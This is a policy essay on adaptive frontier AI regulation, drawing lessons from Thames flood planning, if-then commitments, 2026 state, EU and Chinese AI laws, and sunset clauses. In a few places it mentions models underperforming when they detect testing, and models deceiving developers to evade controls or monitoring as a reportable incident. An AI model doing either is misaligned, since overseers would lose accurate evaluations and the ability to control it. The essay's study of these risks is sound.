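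Planners can also learn that a measure is unnecessary. Research during the plan's preparation lowered the worst-case estimate of the rise in maximum water levels this century from 4.2 metres to 2.7. PreventionWeb reported that the estuary was therefore unlikely to need a barrage that shuts out every tide, at least before 2100.

The plan may nevertheless have fallen behind. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, according to 72news.ru's *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений*. Unnamed officials said that heavy use had worn out the structure and hindered repairs. The 2023 timetable allows 30 years between choosing a replacement and having it in operation, so if the report is right, the choice would have to be made between 2020 and 2030 instead of in 2040. The hydrologist Hannah Cloke had already objected to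 the plan's "wait-and-see attitude" in *Before the flood*, a press article reposted by e-mc2.gr, pointing out that the existing Barrier took 31 years to build after the flood of 1953.

The number of closures gave little warning of this. It reached 50 in the year to mid-2014 but was five or fewer in most years, and in 2021 the agency still found no statistically significant increase. Basing a trigger on an average keeps one stormy winter from setting it off, but a real change also takes longer to detect.

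### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND developed robust decision making, a method for testing a policy before anyone adopts it. Analysts simulate thousands of futures instead of trying to agree on the most likely one, see where the policy fails, and look for what the failures have in common. Then they change the policy and run the test again. RAND has also proposed building national security planning around robustness and decision support instead of forecasting.

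An analyst could apply this method to the earlier example of a reporting duty by varying all its numbers at once, then looking for an addition, such as a power to halt a release quickly, that helps in the cases where reporting does worst. The simulation cannot show how likely those cases are, and it covers only the uncertainties the analyst thought to include.

### A pathway for frontier AI

Published work on AI mostly borrows the general principles of these methods. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends adaptive management as practised in climate policy, and warns that an AI system's behaviour may change abruptly, with effects that spread quickly through connected systems. It also surveys how existing frameworks allow for change. For example, the American standards institute NIST calls its AI risk framework a "living document", which allows revision but does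 not specify what would make it necessary.

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) goes further and recommends that policymakers design AI policies from the start so that they can be reversed, since early interventions can set a course that is hard to correct with later rules. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) calls for rules that would work in several possible futures to 2030. Only *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, calls for the full combination of simulation, signposts and pathways. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance.

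This invented example shows what a complete pathway would need. Suppose the objective is that no developer releases a model that can break into well-defended computer networks by itself, unless its safeguards work. The government starts with reporting, then moves to audits and later to release conditions if the triggers are met. The numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | What it requires | Signpost | Trigger for moving on |
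|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Developers send officials their security test results and reports of serious incidents | Serious problems that officials first hear about from someone else | Two such cases in a year |
| Audits | Independent testers check each new model before release | Share of simulated network attacks that a model completes with its safeguards off | 10% for any model, if testers can also get around its safeguards |
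| Release conditions | Developers may release a model only if its safeguards pass a set test | Attack results of models whose weights anyone can download | One such model reaches 10% |

Each trigger signals that a measure is nearing its sell-by date. Reporting stops working when officials can no longer rely on the reports, and audits are no longer enough when testers find a danger they have no authority to stop. Release conditions lose much of their value once anyone can download an equally capable model, and the government would then have to concentrate on protecting networks. The pathway should also allow the government to withdraw measures. For example, it could drop the audits if no model came near 10% for two years.

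The hard part is lead time. Suppose the danger begins when a model can reliably complete software tasks that take a human expert 40 hours, and that this task length doubles every 4.2 months, the UK AI Security Institute's estimate. If a new law takes two years, the legislature has to start when models can manage only 46-minute tasks. If the doubling takes seven months instead, it has to start when they can manage 3.7-hour tasks. Few legislatures would restrict releases on such evidence.

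But if the law already exists and takes three months to activate, the trigger can be set as late as the point when models can do tasks of about 24 hours, even at the faster rate. This is a strong argument for the government to pass the later stages and their triggers together with the first stage. Doing so would also change the political bargain, because companies that accept a reporting duty would be accepting conditional limits too.

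### If-then commitments

AI companies have already tried something similar. Holden Karnofsky described the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. A developer promises to have specific protections in place if a model gains a specific dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company would have to make sure that users could not easily get that help. The idea was attractive because people who disagreed about when such a model would arrive could still agree on what to do if it did.

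These commitments have a signpost, a trigger and a prepared action, but they lack the map of alternatives, so there is no agreed next step if the prepared action proves too expensive. The company also measures the signpost, decides whether the model has reached the trigger, and can rewrite the commitment.

By 2026 this last weakness had become a practical problem. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had a reason, since a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful one. However, the old pledge was meant for situations like this, when stopping would hurt the company. Unlike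 the Environment Agency, which moves the dates but keeps the required heights, Anthropic changed what it would do once the danger arrived.

Commitments have still affected some releases. In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its safety framework, and limited access to the full capabilities to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). So a company may well act on a trigger if it still has a product to sell afterwards, but a promise to stop altogether is harder to keep without a law that also binds competitors.

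### Finding usable signposts

AI benchmarks rarely stay useful for long, whereas tide gauges measure the same thing every year, with readings at Southend going back to 1911. When FrontierMath's hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra got almost every problem right. A trigger set at a score of 50% would have left little time to respond, and once models score near 100%, the test can't show whether they are still improving.

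The length of tasks that models can complete has no such ceiling in principle, but someone has to write tasks long enough to measure it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which is not the length it can complete reliably. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the 24-hour trigger in the example above would fall in a range that it cannot yet measure well.

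Sea-level readings are also less open to distortion than AI test results. When the Environment Agency analysed its tide gauges, the University of Southampton extracted the long-term trend and the Met Office reviewed the findings. In AI, the developer often runs the test and loses money if a trigger delays the product. Even if the developer is honest, a model may score misleadingly low if it detects that it is being tested. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* adds that where everyone has reason to keep information secret, a signpost may become visible only when it is already time to react. A more sensitive signpost would give earlier warning but more false alarms.

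The contrast with climate can be overstated, though. Haasnoot and colleagues warn that changes in floods and droughts are hard to detect because the weather varies widely from year to year. The Environment Agency could not tell whether recent increases in river flow were persistent or due to chance. And if the officials quoted in 2026 are right, the Barrier's problem came from wear as well as sea level. Planners handle these difficulties by watching several indicators and preferring those that change gradually, such as land use and population.

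For AI, the construction of large data centres is a fairly slow and visible signpost, although it gives only a rough idea of what models will be able to do. A government can also monitor its own performance without requesting information from any company. If officials need four months to assess a model and developers release a better model every three months, reporting will soon stop being an adequate measure, whatever the benchmarks show.

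### Which parts of the method survive

The parts of climate adaptation planning that depend on projecting a smooth trend do not transfer well to AI. The Environment Agency can give a date for raising a wall and correct it every five years, but a date for AI audits could be wrong by years within months of being published. No model of AI progress can calculate sell-by dates as a flood model can, so any pathway would depend heavily on expert judgement. A government would have to review its signposts several times a year and replace those that stopped working. It would also need a rule for inconclusive tests, because a developer could otherwise avoid a trigger by testing poorly. The safer rule is to treat the trigger as reached after an inconclusive test until someone shows otherwise.

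The method's practices of stating an objective and describing in advance how each measure will fail still apply to AI. Most reporting and transparency duties in AI policy lack such a description, so it is hard to tell whether they are effective. Working back from the danger to find when a decision is needed matters even more for AI than for floods, because there is less time to recover from a late start. The Dutch planners would keep land free so that a later government could raise the lake. The equivalent for AI is to enact the legal powers and hire the testers before a trigger is reached.

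## What do the early frontier AI laws require?

By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and China had rules requiring AI developers to give information to the government or the public. President Trump and six technology companies had also signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The first American law, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), served as a model for New York and Illinois. Most of these rules let developers train and release what they like, but the last column of the table shows some exceptions.

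| Instrument | Who it covers | What they must file or publish | Main deadlines | Maximum penalty | Limits on training or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Public safety framework and a report on each new model; incident reports and internal-use risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Risk summaries: every three months or on the developer's own schedule | $1 million per violation | None, but large developers must follow their own frameworks |
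| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same thresholds, for models with a link to New York | Similar documents, plus registration, with an office of the Department of Financial Services | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Risk summaries: quarterly. Registration: by 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Large developers may not operate unregistered |
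| Illinois: SB 315, from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Same thresholds | Similar documents, plus registration and a yearly independent audit, with the state emergency agency; incident reports also go to the Attorney General | Incidents: as in New York. Audit report: public within 30 days of receipt | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for failing to register | Large developers may not operate unregistered |
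| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; stricter duties above 10^25 operations | Public summary of training content; technical documents, risk information and incident reports for the AI Office | Notice of reaching the threshold: two weeks. Incidents: without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
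| China: algorithm and generative AI filing | Public services able to influence opinion or mobilise people | Algorithm details and a security assessment, with the internet regulator | Algorithms: within 10 working days of launch. Generative AI: before launch, in practice | 100,000 yuan under the algorithm rules; suspension of the service | Public generative services need clearance |
| United States: White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies that signed | Nothing | None | None | None |

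### "Trust but verify"

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter AI safety bill and asked a group of academics to advise him on an alternative. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended an approach called "trust but verify". The government lets AI companies design their own safety practices, because they know far more about their models than officials do, but requires them to disclose enough for others to check those practices. One of the report's historical examples was the tobacco industry, where companies knew about the harm from smoking long before the public did.

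*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma, because the disclosures should help legislators write better rules later. The paper is not a neutral source, since its co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar also co-led the 2025 report. But *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's study for the centre-right American think tank AEI, also calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

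SB 53 does more to establish trust than verification. The California Legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and it mostly turned that practice into a duty, which keeps the cost to them low. SB 53 gives the state no power to inspect a company or test a model, so officials have to rely on whistleblowers, incident reports and the threat of a lawsuit over false statements. The 2025 report also favoured independent evaluation, with legal protection for outside researchers, but SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate.

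### California's SB 53 in detail

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes any later training the developer does to modify the model. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and release date. Most other duties and the civil penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money would have to report incidents, but the state could not fine it under SB 53 for failing to do so.

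The law is about "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
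- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes discrimination and job losses, however many people they affect. It also excludes harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere.

Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles these risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, how it decides whether its safeguards are good enough and how it protects unreleased model weights. The legislature set no minimum standard for any of them, so a company can choose a very high threshold for what it regards as dangerous.

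But the company must then comply with its own framework. If it has promised to hold back a model until certain safeguards are ready, releasing the model early is a violation. This gives some legal force to the if-then commitments that companies used to make voluntarily. Companies can still change their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so SB 53 would not prevent a change like the one Anthropic made to its policy in February 2026.

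When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can include these summaries in the "system card" that many developers already publish with a new model. It may publish them on the day of release, which would leave outsiders no time to object beforehand. The developer may remove trade secrets and sensitive security information, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

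A company may also use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and the public receives no report on the model during that time. Every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule", large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer that chooses another schedule must notify the office in writing but does not need its approval. Developers submit the summaries confidentially through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The portal also accepts incident reports from the public.

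Frontier developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the same office. SB 53 covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
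- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another appropriate authority within 24 hours. The theft of a model's weights is not a critical safety incident if nobody has been hurt. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were an early test of this definition.

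Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so the public will learn much less from them than officials do. The state may share the reports with the federal government, and from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor a yearly summary that omits company names.

SB 53 gives special protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for warning the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly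 updates to the person who raised the concern. Other employees who discover a danger have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold for a large developer, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. Bad publicity may deter them more than the fine. The law does not require developers to get a license, and it does not ban training or releasing any model.

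### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains that the amendments adopted California's thresholds but kept a much shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning facts that give them reason to believe it did. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), they must still file this report if they have given the separate 24-hour warning about an imminent danger to life. Officials should hear about problems sooner than in California, although a company may know little about the cause after three days.

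New York also gives developers less freedom over their internal-use summaries. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that current guidance sets quarterly deadlines. But the final law has no audit requirement or whistleblower protections, and its fines are lower than originally proposed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

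New York is also building some capacity to evaluate AI systems. A new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will independently test advanced systems and help officials review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Hochul is also considering requiring emergency shutdown mechanisms. That requirement would take the law well beyond disclosure.

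In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Large developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report.

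The audit goes beyond information because an outsider checks whether a company has done what it promised. But the auditor only has to assess compliance with the law, not whether a model is safe. A company that follows a weak framework could pass, and an auditor who finds a serious failure cannot stop a release.

New York and Illinois also have a rule that resembles a licence. Section 1428 of the RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the costs. Illinois has almost the same prohibition, but it works as a registration requirement. The Illinois statement mainly covers the company's names, offices, owners and contact details, and the law gives officials no express power to reject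 it because a model is dangerous. An unregistered company in Illinois faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three state laws amount to a national standard in practice, because the leading developers operate across the country. If so, the strictest version of each duty will probably matter most. For example, a company that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours gains little from California's 15-day deadline.

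### The EU AI Act

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must generally keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold or learning that it will be reached.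 It must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

The EU's duty to reduce risks already goes beyond disclosure. The Commission can ask whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, whereas an American developer can satisfy the state laws by describing its safeguards accurately and following its own framework.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show they comply with the Act. Its signatories send the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk, normally by the time of release. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. They also promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable,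 using criteria they set in advance. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the Act still applies to companies that reject the Code.

The Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it. It can also require a provider to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission holds these powers in reserve, and how they might work in a crisis is a separate problem. They would not stop a company from training the same model elsewhere or retrieve weights that have already been published.

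The fines can also be much larger than the American ones. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states.

### China's filing system

China's system began with recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos or news for users. Since March 2022, services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. They must file within ten working days of launch and include a security self-assessment. In August 2023 China extended the filing duty to generative AI services with the same capacity and added a security assessment.

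In practice, companies need clearance before they offer such a service to the public. A 2024 technical standard describes the tests. Companies prepare at least 2,000 questions covering different risks. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. Many of the questions concern political content, discrimination and other unlawful or harmful speech.

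China's system is therefore a binding limit on release, although companies experience it as a filing procedure. It also targets different dangers than the American laws do. It has no threshold for training compute, and the generative AI rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. A developer could train a very capable model for internal use without having to file, while a much weaker public chatbot would need clearance.

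### The White House Accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 creates no legal duties. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with Trump. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and prevent the models from hacking other systems. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether these controls work, and a committee of independent board members will oversee the process. As written, these commitments provide for more outside scrutiny than SB 53 requires.

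But each company can choose its own auditor and tests. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The companies do not have to publish the results or send them to the government, and they face no penalty for breaking a promise. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

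The federal government also has a procedure for examining models before release, though developers can decline to take part. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 allows officials to spend up to a month examining the national security risks of the most advanced systems, Newsday reported.

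## How can early rules be kept easy to change?

California, New York and Illinois use the same threshold, 10^26 computing operations, to decide which models their AI laws cover. Nobody knows whether that threshold will still cover the right models in 2030, and each state would have to pass a new act to change it. Legislators can prepare for the need to change a rule by giving the law an end date, requiring regular reviews, letting an agency update the definitions, or writing duties that start only when a stated condition is met.

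### Sunset clauses and review clauses

A law with a sunset clause expires unless the legislature renews it. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that such laws let legislators act on what they know about a new risk and decide again once they have learned more. Sofia Ranchordás defended sunset clauses for fast-changing technologies on similar grounds in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). Both arguments depend on legislators actually reconsidering the law later.

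A draft US federal bill would displace state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The EU set a softer time limit on the European Commission's power to amend parts of the AI Act. Under *Article 97*, the power lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically for another five, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must report on the power at least nine months before each period ends, which gives critics a scheduled chance to challenge it.

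SB 53 contains a review clause, which Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.14* (2025) reproduces. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consult academics, companies and the open-source community, and consider the thresholds in federal law and international standards. The official list in State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives no end date for these annual reports.

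The Department can only advise, so the threshold stays the same unless the legislature passes a bill. The review also covers only those three definitions, and not, for example, the definition of a critical safety incident.

### Why legislators measure computing power

A law aimed at the most capable models needs a test that spares small companies. Training compute is attractive because a developer can calculate it before training begins. If a company rents 20,000 chips that each carry out 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they will reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 145 days, so the company knows months ahead that the law will apply. Capability is closer to what legislators care about, but nobody can measure it until the model exists, and experts disagree about how to measure it.

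Under SB 53's review clause, the Department has to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before they train or release a model, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold meets these criteria, so they will tend to keep it in place even if it becomes a worse guide to danger.

### How thresholds age

As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford to train models above a fixed computing threshold, including companies whose models are no longer exceptional. Better training methods also let developers reach the same capability with less computing. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, developers could match a model at California's threshold with a tenth of the computing after about three years and four months. A fixed threshold can therefore end up covering ordinary models while missing dangerous ones.

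Winter and Bullock illustrate this with SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but it is so far below $100 million that the threshold would have been nearly useless within months, and California would have needed a new bill to correct it.

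Measuring computation instead of dollars would not have solved this. At $2 an hour per chip, $6 million pays for three million chip-hours. At the chip speed assumed above, that comes to about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is 4% of the threshold in SB 53 and less than half of the EU's.

R1 also shows why training after the main run matters, since its developers used such training to turn an existing base model into a better reasoner. SB 53 counts the computing used for this further training, but not the computing a finished model uses to work on an answer.

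Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Legislators should lower it as training becomes more efficient if they want to cover every model above some level of danger, or raise it as the leading companies use more computing if they want to cover only those companies. SB 53's review is more likely to raise it than lower it, because the Department must keep the definitions fixed on models and developers "at the frontier". But a model that can help someone build a weapon in 2026 will be no safer in 2029, when it may be far behind the frontier and a small company may be able to train one like it.

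### Definitions that an agency can update

Winter and Bullock would let a regulator define "frontier model" and regularly revise the definition, since an agency can usually act faster than a legislature. The EU has partly done this. Under *Article 51*, the European Commission must amend the threshold of 10^25 training operations when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. It can also designate a single model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The criteria listed by the Future of Life Institute include the model's size, its training data and the kinds of input and output it handles. A model like R1 could therefore come under the stricter European duties even though its training used little computing.

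The Commission has so far been slow to use its power over the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to brief EU countries on an update in September 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on their own companies. In early 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its 2026 priorities, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) noted that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months. The consolidated text of July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

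This record weakens the argument from speed. An agency can act without a new law, but it faces much of the same lobbying as a legislature and may have no deadline. The Commission can also change only the number. Winter and Bullock point out that it cannot change the fact that the AI Act regulates models instead of companies. As a result, companies are often unsure whether modifying a model creates a new one with its own duties.

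There is also a good argument for fixed definitions. A start-up raising money for a training run needs to know which rules will apply when the run ends, and a number in a statute gives it more assurance than one that officials can revise. Earlier versions of SB 1047 had a more flexible definition, and Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the $100 million threshold to reassure small companies. An agency that can redefine "frontier model" also decides how much of the industry the law governs. Winter and Bullock accept that this can raise constitutional problems, and they would reduce those problems by limiting what the legislature delegates.

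A legislature can meet most of this objection by setting the definition's revenue threshold itself, such as SB 53's $500 million, and letting an agency change only the compute threshold, within stated limits. Small companies would then stay exempt from the heavier duties whatever the agency did. The drawback is that this would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

### Duties that start when a condition is met

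The compute threshold is a simple condition, since the EU's stricter duties start when a model reaches it. As with companies' if-then commitments, legislators don't have to predict when that will happen, but they must choose a condition that will still make sense when it does.

A more unusual condition in SB 53 ties its incident-reporting rules to federal law. According to the text on Counsel Stack, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it is meant to deal with catastrophic risk and its incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. If a developer then declares that it will follow the federal standard, California treats it as complying with the state's reporting rules. If the federal standard later falls short, the office must revoke the designation, and the state's rules apply again.

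Companies avoid filing the same report twice, and the state can still return to its own requirement. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard and then breaks it also violates California law, so even otherwise unenforceable federal guidance could become binding on a company that had opted in. But officials have to make the switch to the federal standard and back, so someone in California has to notice if that standard weakens.

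### What happens when a law expires

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a good test of sunset clauses because it resembles the early AI measures. It encourages companies to share information about cyber threats with each other and the US government, and protects them from certain lawsuits, antitrust claims and public disclosure when they do. Congress set the law to expire after ten years. According to *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), published by the American security think tank CNAS, the sunset was meant to prompt debate about the legal protections, safeguard civil liberties and keep the law up to date.

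A few months before the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act was due to expire, almost everyone expected Congress to renew it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025). But Congress let it lapse twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Each time, Congress revived the law through a government funding bill. A third funding bill in September 2026 moved the expiry date to 11 December.

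None of this was a review of the law. The February renewal changed only the expiration date, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. The law's definitions still do not mention AI, although Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that some observers think new definitions are vital. The definitions also do not explicitly cover the control systems of pipelines and power plants, which attackers have targeted.

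Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, held up its renewal over a separate issue. He wanted any long renewal to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) describes the result as a blockade of a law with support in both parties. The sunset clause meant Paul could gain leverage just by holding up the renewal, when he would otherwise have needed a majority to change the law.

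The deadline prompted some substantive proposals. The defence bill that the House passed in July 2026 would renew the law until 2035, add a definition of AI and update the procedures for sharing, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. But by November the Senate had not begun to debate its own version, after a procedural vote failed for unrelated reasons.

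The damage from the lapses seems modest, though the evidence is mostly testimony. About a month into the first lapse, a senior official at the federal cybersecurity agency said that sharing was "holding steady" (The Record, *Cyber info sharing 'holding steady' despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says*, 2025). CNAS cites a health-sector security chief who saw companies become less willing to share, and an industry representative who said companies consulted lawyers more often. Michael Daniel, who leads an association for sharing threat information, told Roll Call that he had seen little change but that the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. Congress backdated the law's protections in February (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026), but companies could not have counted on that during the lapses.

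Uncertainty about the 2015 cyber information-sharing law now extends to AI policy. The US Treasury set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to help find and fix software vulnerabilities as AI systems improve. Industry groups quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) warned that Gold Eagle depends on the law's protections.

A legislature reconsiders a law when it examines how the law has worked and decides whether to keep, change or end it. In a routine renewal, it only postpones the expiry date. In an accidental expiry, the law ends even though most legislators want to keep it. By late November 2026, the legislature had routinely renewed the 2015 law three times and accidentally let it expire twice, but had not completed a reconsideration of it.

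The expiry of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, came closer to a deliberate decision. In April 2026 the House passed a renewal with new checks on FBI searches for information about Americans. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the Senate voted 52 to 47 in June against taking it up, and the law expired that month. Congress was arguing about the law itself, but it had not decided to stop the surveillance, which existing court orders allow until March 2027.

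CNAS concludes that Congress should make the 2015 law permanent, or at least extend it for much longer, and use ordinary hearings and amendments to update it. The two cases support this conclusion for information-sharing, but they come from one unusually divided legislature and don't show that Congress would have updated a permanent law any sooner.

Legislatures can revise a law that has no sunset clause if enough members want to. The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026, less than two years after the Act took effect, and postponed the duties for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The amendments also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. They came into force six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to begin, so an approaching start date can force a decision much as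 an expiry date does.

### Choosing a device for each measure

Reporting duties, transparency duties and registries are best left without an end date and reviewed regularly. They cost little, so keeping a useless one for a few extra years does little harm. An accidental lapse could do more harm, because a developer would no longer have to report an embarrassing incident. However, the legislature can ignore a review. California could strengthen SB 53 by requiring the legislature to vote on the Department of Technology's recommendations within a few months of receiving them.

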